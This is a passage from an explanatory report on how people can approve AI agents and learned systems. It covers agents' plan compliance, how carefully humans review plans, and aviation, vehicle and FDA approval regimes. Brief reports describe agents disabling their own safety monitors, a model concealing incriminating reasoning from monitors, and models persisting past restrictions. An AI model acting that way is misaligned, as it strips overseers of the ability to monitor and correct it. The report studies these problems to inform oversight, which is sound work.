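| Fixing software | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Live web tasks | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37 to 50 percent of plans with four or five steps, 5 to 21 percent of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. The strongest models of 2026 may do better than these three.

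For distilled trees, the share of runs with a disagreement was an upper bound on how much riskier the network could be than the tree. The same reasoning would give DeepSeek-V4 a bound of 72.6 percentage points on the household tasks, which is too high to be reassuring. The true bound may be even higher, because the measure ignores extra actions, which can do harm.

The measure is also strict, since a single skipped step counts as a departure. It is hard to apply too, and when two people judged 100 of the household runs, their agreement was only 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The program that produced the figures agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Judging whether an agent followed a prose plan therefore takes some interpretation.

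Broader steps are easier to check. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) studied 21,120 runs in which four older models tried to fix software. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch it, and validate the patch. When people and software sorted individual actions into these four phases, their agreement score was 0.99.

Liu and colleagues score compliance by multiplying three numbers and taking the cube root: the share of planned phases the agent performed, the share it performed in the right order, and a penalty factor for unplanned kinds of work. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has done half the planned phases, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63. With a version of the plan that had a closing summary, three of the four models averaged between 0.73 and 0.92. The fourth, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 0.68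 on the bugs it fixed and 0.44 on those it didn't fix.

GPT-5 mini often skipped the plan's reproduction test when a bug was easy. When the researchers changed the plan to put that test after the patch, Devstral-small still ran it first. As a run grows longer, the model also has more files and error messages to attend to besides the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models but clearly raised compliance for only one. On a harder set of bugs, compliance fell by an average of 13 percent.

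### Does the plan cause the behaviour?

An agent's behaviour can also match its plan because the agent would have acted that way without one. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still went through most of the standard phases. To tell whether an agent is following its plan, someone has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes too.

*The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) tested pairs of plans on 160 customer-service and office tasks. In each task, the agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first, and the paired plans differed only in which one they put first. On the retail tasks, one model looked up a given item first in 90.9 percent of runs when the plan put it first, 0.3 percent when the plan put the other item first, and 84.9 percent when there was no plan. Comparing only the first and last of these figures would greatly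 understate the plan's effect.

Across all task groups and both models, switching the priority changed how often the agent made a given choice by 60 to 99 percentage points. A plan can therefore strongly affect an agent's next step. Li and colleagues kept the plan in view and measured only one choice, so this result doesn't rule out agents drifting away from long plans. In a separate set of 1,080 complete tasks, the effect of having a plan ranged from a 19.4-point drop in the success rate to an 8.3-point rise.

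Many agents also write out their reasoning as they work, which could warn a supervisor that they are about to depart from the plan. This warning is more reliable for some models than for others. A commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, *gpt 6 astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, concludes that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and can avoid incriminating itself in its written reasoning.

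### How carefully people review plans

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. One flawed plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, although the agent could perform only one action per step. Among people who couldn't edit the plans, 79 to 97 percent trusted the flawed plans and 81 to 97 percent trusted the correct ones, depending on the task and group.

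Letting people edit the plans helped with the currency exchange, but it lowered the average quality of plans that were already correct from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. The agent carried out even top-rated plans correctly only 66.7 percent of the time. It used GPT-3.5, so this rate is out of date, but one of its failures could happen with any model. The plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but it left the choice of itinerary to the agent, which usually chose one that didn't meet the user's requirements. When no one checked each action, only about 5 percent of the runs for this trip succeeded.

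Professionals can also approve plans carelessly. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans with little scrutiny. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the changes or expected to check the code later. One said repeated requests for confirmation had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". The paper also cites a workplace system, HULA, in which engineers approved 82 percent of the plans, though the approval rate doesn't show how carefully they read them.

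In the experiment with 16 developers, reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in ordinary plan mode and 18.0 minutes with Waypoint, including the time the agent spent on revisions. Developers using Waypoint asked for tests or evidence 20 times, compared with 6 times in ordinary plan mode. They were also more willing to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on a short quiz about the code and the plan.

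Reading a plan carefully might not predict very well whether the run will succeed. Oota and colleagues had a language model grade the plans for the household tasks, and the correlation between a plan's grade and the run's success was never above 0.18.

### When the world differs from the plan

A plan that allows too little discretion can also cause harm. Suppose a customer sends an automatic reply with the news that its owner died last week. The invoice program would send its reminder anyway, while an agent with some discretion could hold the reminder and tell the manager.

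Liu and colleagues found that each model fixed some bugs only when it worked without a plan. In the cases they examined, the plan required a test that reproduced the bug, and the model wrote a faulty test and repeatedly tried to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that the models may have seen some of these solutions in training.

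Oota and colleagues compared software that held the agent to a fixed plan with software that let it revise the rest of the plan after each step. Revising had the higher success rate in 7 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, including all three for household tasks, and the fixed plan did better in the other five. Letting agents revise their plans is therefore valuable in some settings, but this evidence doesn't support allowing it everywhere.

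An agent can also stop and ask for a new approval when the plan no longer fits. Felder and colleagues recommend this whenever there is a change in the scope of an approval or in the assumptions or evidence behind it. But it is hard to decide what counts as a change. Software can easily detect an email to an address that isn't on the customer list, but not a reminder that has become tactless. If the model decides when to ask, the approver is again relying on the model's discretion.

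A second model can do some of this checking. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a model reviewed 18 actions by a simulated assistant. It referred ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The other three were within the task, and too many interruptions like these could lead users to answer "yes, yes, yes" automatically more often.

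The manager could reduce interruptions by requiring approval only when the agent adds something, not when it leaves something out. This would suit the invoices, since a late reminder does little damage. It would suit software less well, because six of the seven requests that agents failed to fulfil in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or delivery in stages.

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes letting an agent take at most *T* actions in a row without human involvement, and only after experience has shown that shorter sequences carry very low risk. This limit doesn't depend on interpreting the plan, but an agent could still do harm within it by sending a single email.

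### What an approver needs to know about the model

The manager mainly needs to know how well the model writes reminders before approving the invoice program, but needs to know much more before approving a prose plan, starting with how often this model, running in the same software, departs from plans of similar length. The 3/*n* rule can put an upper limit on that rate, but only if the test tasks resemble real use and the model doesn't follow its plan more closely when it detects a test.

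The manager also needs to know what the model does when a step fails. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its earlier models stopped when they met a restriction and returned to the user, while a newer one often kept trying. An earlier model and the newer one could write identical plans but behave very differently if the customer list were locked. Models can also differ in how broadly they read an instruction. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes an October 2026 report by OpenAI that two agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during coding jobs. OpenAI said it had not determined whether the agents had followed instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring.

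A prose plan doesn't remove any of the agent's tools, so the manager should also check what the agent could do if it ignored the plan. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends setting limits on what an agent may do separately from the user's request, and keeping those limits in place when the agent changes its plan. If the invoice agent has no access to account settings, it can't suspend an account through them, however it interprets the plan.

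If the developer replaces the model, the manager needs new evidence about its behaviour, even if the new model writes the same plan.

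## What do regulators accept in place of a readable plan?

Regulators of aircraft, cars and medical devices face a harder version of the invoice manager's problem. A company asks them to approve a network that nobody can read, and may want to replace it a few months later. Aviation authorities have so far allowed learned functions only in jobs where a failure does limited harm. Vehicle authorities ask for a written argument that the car is safe. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a written plan for changes to the network before the company makes them.

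### Why aviation's usual evidence fails

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept the DO-178C standard for aircraft software. It gives each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its failure could have, and the level determines how much of the code the tests must exercise.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Structural coverage required |
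|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement, both outcomes of every decision, and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | None |

MC/DC checks whether each condition can change a decision by itself. At Level C, a failure could reduce the safety margin and increase the pilot's workload (Avionics News, 2023).

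Developers write the tests from the software's requirements, then measure which code the tests ran. Code that never ran suggests that a requirement is missing or that the program does something nobody asked for. Suppose the drone's program contained a line that lands the drone whenever it faces exactly north. No requirement mentions north, so the tests would probably never run that line, and the coverage report would list it as code that never ran.

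A network has no separate line of code for such a fault. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give a network 100 percent coverage, so one that landed the drone whenever it faced north would score as well as one that didn't. Engineers also can't trace individual weights back to requirements. Level D requires no coverage, so regulators lose nothing there, but at Levels A and B they lose evidence they rely on heavily.

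### What EASA asks for under learning assurance

EASA's replacement for a readable plan is *learning assurance*, which it set out in a March 2024 concept paper. EASA defines this as systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements, cope with new inputs and withstand disturbances.

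The developer first declares an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. For the bridge drone, these might be daylight, no ice and winds of up to 10 metres per second. The data must represent the whole domain, with accurate labels and no critical gaps. If the training flights only covered winds of up to 7 metres per second, the developer must collect data in stronger winds. The developer also documents how it produced each version of the network, from the raw data to the training run, so that investigators can look for the cause of a fault.

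EASA also wants a numerical bound on how well the network generalises to inputs it has not seen. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. With 95 percent confidence, the true error rate exceeds the error rate on *n* independent test cases by at most √(ln 20 / (2*n*)). For 10,000 cases, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million cases. If the network makes no errors in the tests, the 3/*n* rule gives a tighter bound. Both bounds apply only to conditions like those of the tests, so they give little assurance about a network flying outside its declared domain. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers typically combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis.

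Monitoring continues after approval. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect declining performance, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour. The system must also record data for accident investigators.

The 2024 concept paper requires developers to explain the network's results to engineers and users as far as practicable. It accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box", and that other safety measures may have to deal with the remaining risk. The backup controllers used in runtime assurance could be one such measure.

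### Where aviation draws the line

Even with all this evidence, EASA says it will initially accept no learned components at Level A or B. Components trained without labelled data can only be Level D. The first release of ED-324, a joint American and European standard, is also limited to Levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected that release in mid-2026.

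EASA's stated reasons are limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting the most demanding objectives. A rough calculation also supports setting the limit there. Guidance for large aircraft allows a major failure at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. By the 3/*n* rule, 100 aircraft flying continuously without a failure could demonstrate the first rate in about four months. The second would take 34 years and the third about 3,400 years. DO-178C relies on a disciplined development process rather than this kind of testing, but regulators do not yet have an equally trusted process for networks.

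The European limits are still guidance, but binding rules are on the way. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. It covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them under their oversight (Level 2). These levels describe the machine's authority and are separate from the letters A to D, which describe the harm a failure could do. The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

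The detailed guidance of 2024 did not cover reinforcement learning. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed new issue of the concept paper that adds it, and comments closed on August 12. The new issue also explores Level 3 systems, some of which would operate with no human present. A bridge drone that flies itself would belong at this level.

### Learned functions close to approval

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed in writing on how the company could show compliance for a neural network. The evidence consists of the network's design and operating domain, its training data and process, and its test results. The network only recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Collins built it to replace an algorithm that needed much more computation, and chose it as a trial because a failure would be minor (Level D). The agreement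 covers the method of approval and doesn't show that the network is in service.

Daedalean, a Swiss company, aimed for a higher level with a camera system that detects other aircraft and alerts the pilot. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reports that the system is intended for Level C and that the FAA and EASA had completed two of four audits by June 2025. The company's chief executive told Scerri (2025), in *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*, that the developers test the network on data they didn't use for training, then lock it so it can't change in flight. He hoped for certification by the end of that year. In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no safety-critical AI had yet received certification for civil aviation. EASA's September 2026 account of its recent work lists guidance,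 proposed rules and research, but no approved product.

Both functions rely on a pilot to catch mistakes. In the apartment-price experiments, people often failed to correct a model's obvious error, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

### How a safety case works for driverless cars

A driverless car has no human operator to check its decisions, so vehicle authorities can't limit the network to giving advice. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. One of the two parallel texts, Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, a global technical regulation, also suits countries such as the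 United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from the road, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules. Neither draft relies mainly on a driving test with a pass mark. An auditor examines how the company manages safety throughout the system's life. The company tests the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Its simulators must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). After the launch, the company must keep monitoring the cars and reporting on their performance.

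A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market (Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). The main claim is that the system can perform the whole driving task without unreasonable risk. The manufacturer divides this claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence.

Suppose one of those claims is that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The manufacturer offers 10,000 simulated crossings in which the car always stopped, and 200 track tests in which the real car behaved as the simulator predicted. An assessor can follow this argument without understanding the network. She might notice that all the pedestrians in the track tests wore light clothing, so there is no evidence that the simulator is accurate for dark clothing. The manufacturer then has to run more tests or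 keep the car off the road at night.

A safety case's argument is readable even though the policy isn't, so a reviewer can look for missing branches much as she would in a plan. But the people who write it want it to succeed, which can be dangerous. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. Engineers could inspect every pipe in that aircraft, whereas a safety case for a network has fewer such independent checks, so the quality of the assessor matters even more.

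The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules but called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" (FIA, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026).

National rules can also set a standard for comparison. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which driverless vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation.

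California used such a power in October 2023. A human driver had hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and thrown her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department acted on what the car had done and on its loss of trust in the company's reports, without needing to find the fault in the network.

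### Approving future versions of a medical device

Developers who expect to retrain a network can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the agency finished its guidance for AI in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects, according to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

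Suppose a device flags possible strokes on brain scans, and its manufacturer proposes this plan:

1. Retrain the network every three months on new scans.
2. Test it on 1,000 fresh scans of patients who had a stroke.
3. If it detects at least 920 of the strokes, release it.
4. If it detects fewer, keep the current version.

This branching plan tells the manufacturer, rather than the network, what to do. The reviewer can check it for gaps as she would any written plan. For example, it has no branch for a network that detects more strokes by raising many more false alarms, so she would ask for a second test on healthy patients.

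She should also ask how many attempts the manufacturer may make. A network that really detects only 90 percent of strokes has about a 2 percent chance of passing this test. If the manufacturer trains ten such networks, tests each on a fresh set of scans and releases any that passes, the chance of releasing a substandard one is about 18 percent.

The FDA thus approves versions that do not exist yet, based on the tests they will have to pass. Those tests can't catch a weakness that the scans don't reveal. The arrangement is still stricter than trusting the training process alone, because the agency reviews the first version, and each later one has to meet criteria that the manufacturer can't quietly relax. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application. A manufacturer that departs from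 its plan without one can lose the right to sell the changed device.

| | What the regulator approves | Main evidence | What reopens or ends approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A fixed network, within a stated domain and level | Data records, separate tests, generalisation bounds, safety assessment | A change to the network or its hardware, or danger in service |
| Driving | The driving system and the company's safety management | Safety case, audit, three kinds of test, reports from the road | Unreasonable risk in service, or misleading reports |
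| Medicine | The current device and a plan for changing it | Tests of the current version, and criteria for later ones | A change outside the plan, or danger in service |

### Should regulators judge the process or the network?

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft ED-324 standard emphasises how developers build a network over how the finished network performs. The agency wants requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour outside the operating domain. CoinRun supports this concern, since a normal training process produced agents that ran past the coin.

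Some in the industry would go further and ignore how a function works internally. "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," says Ford, interviewed in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, who would verify each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. This approach is reasonable for a system that advises on cruising altitude, because a few thousand hours of testing can reveal most of what matters. It is much less convincing at Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, because no practical amount of testing could show that such failures are rare enough.

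*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) says that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives developers little guidance on how to turn assumptions about an aircraft's operation into requirements for a network and its data.

Readable software has failed badly too. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a conventional program repeatedly pushed the nose down. The program followed its specification, but the specification let it act on a single faulty sensor. Boeing changed the program to compare two sensors and to push the nose down only once per event. Because the program was readable, regulators could check those rules directly. If the program had been a network, Boeing could have retrained it, but regulators would have needed new evidence about everything else it did.
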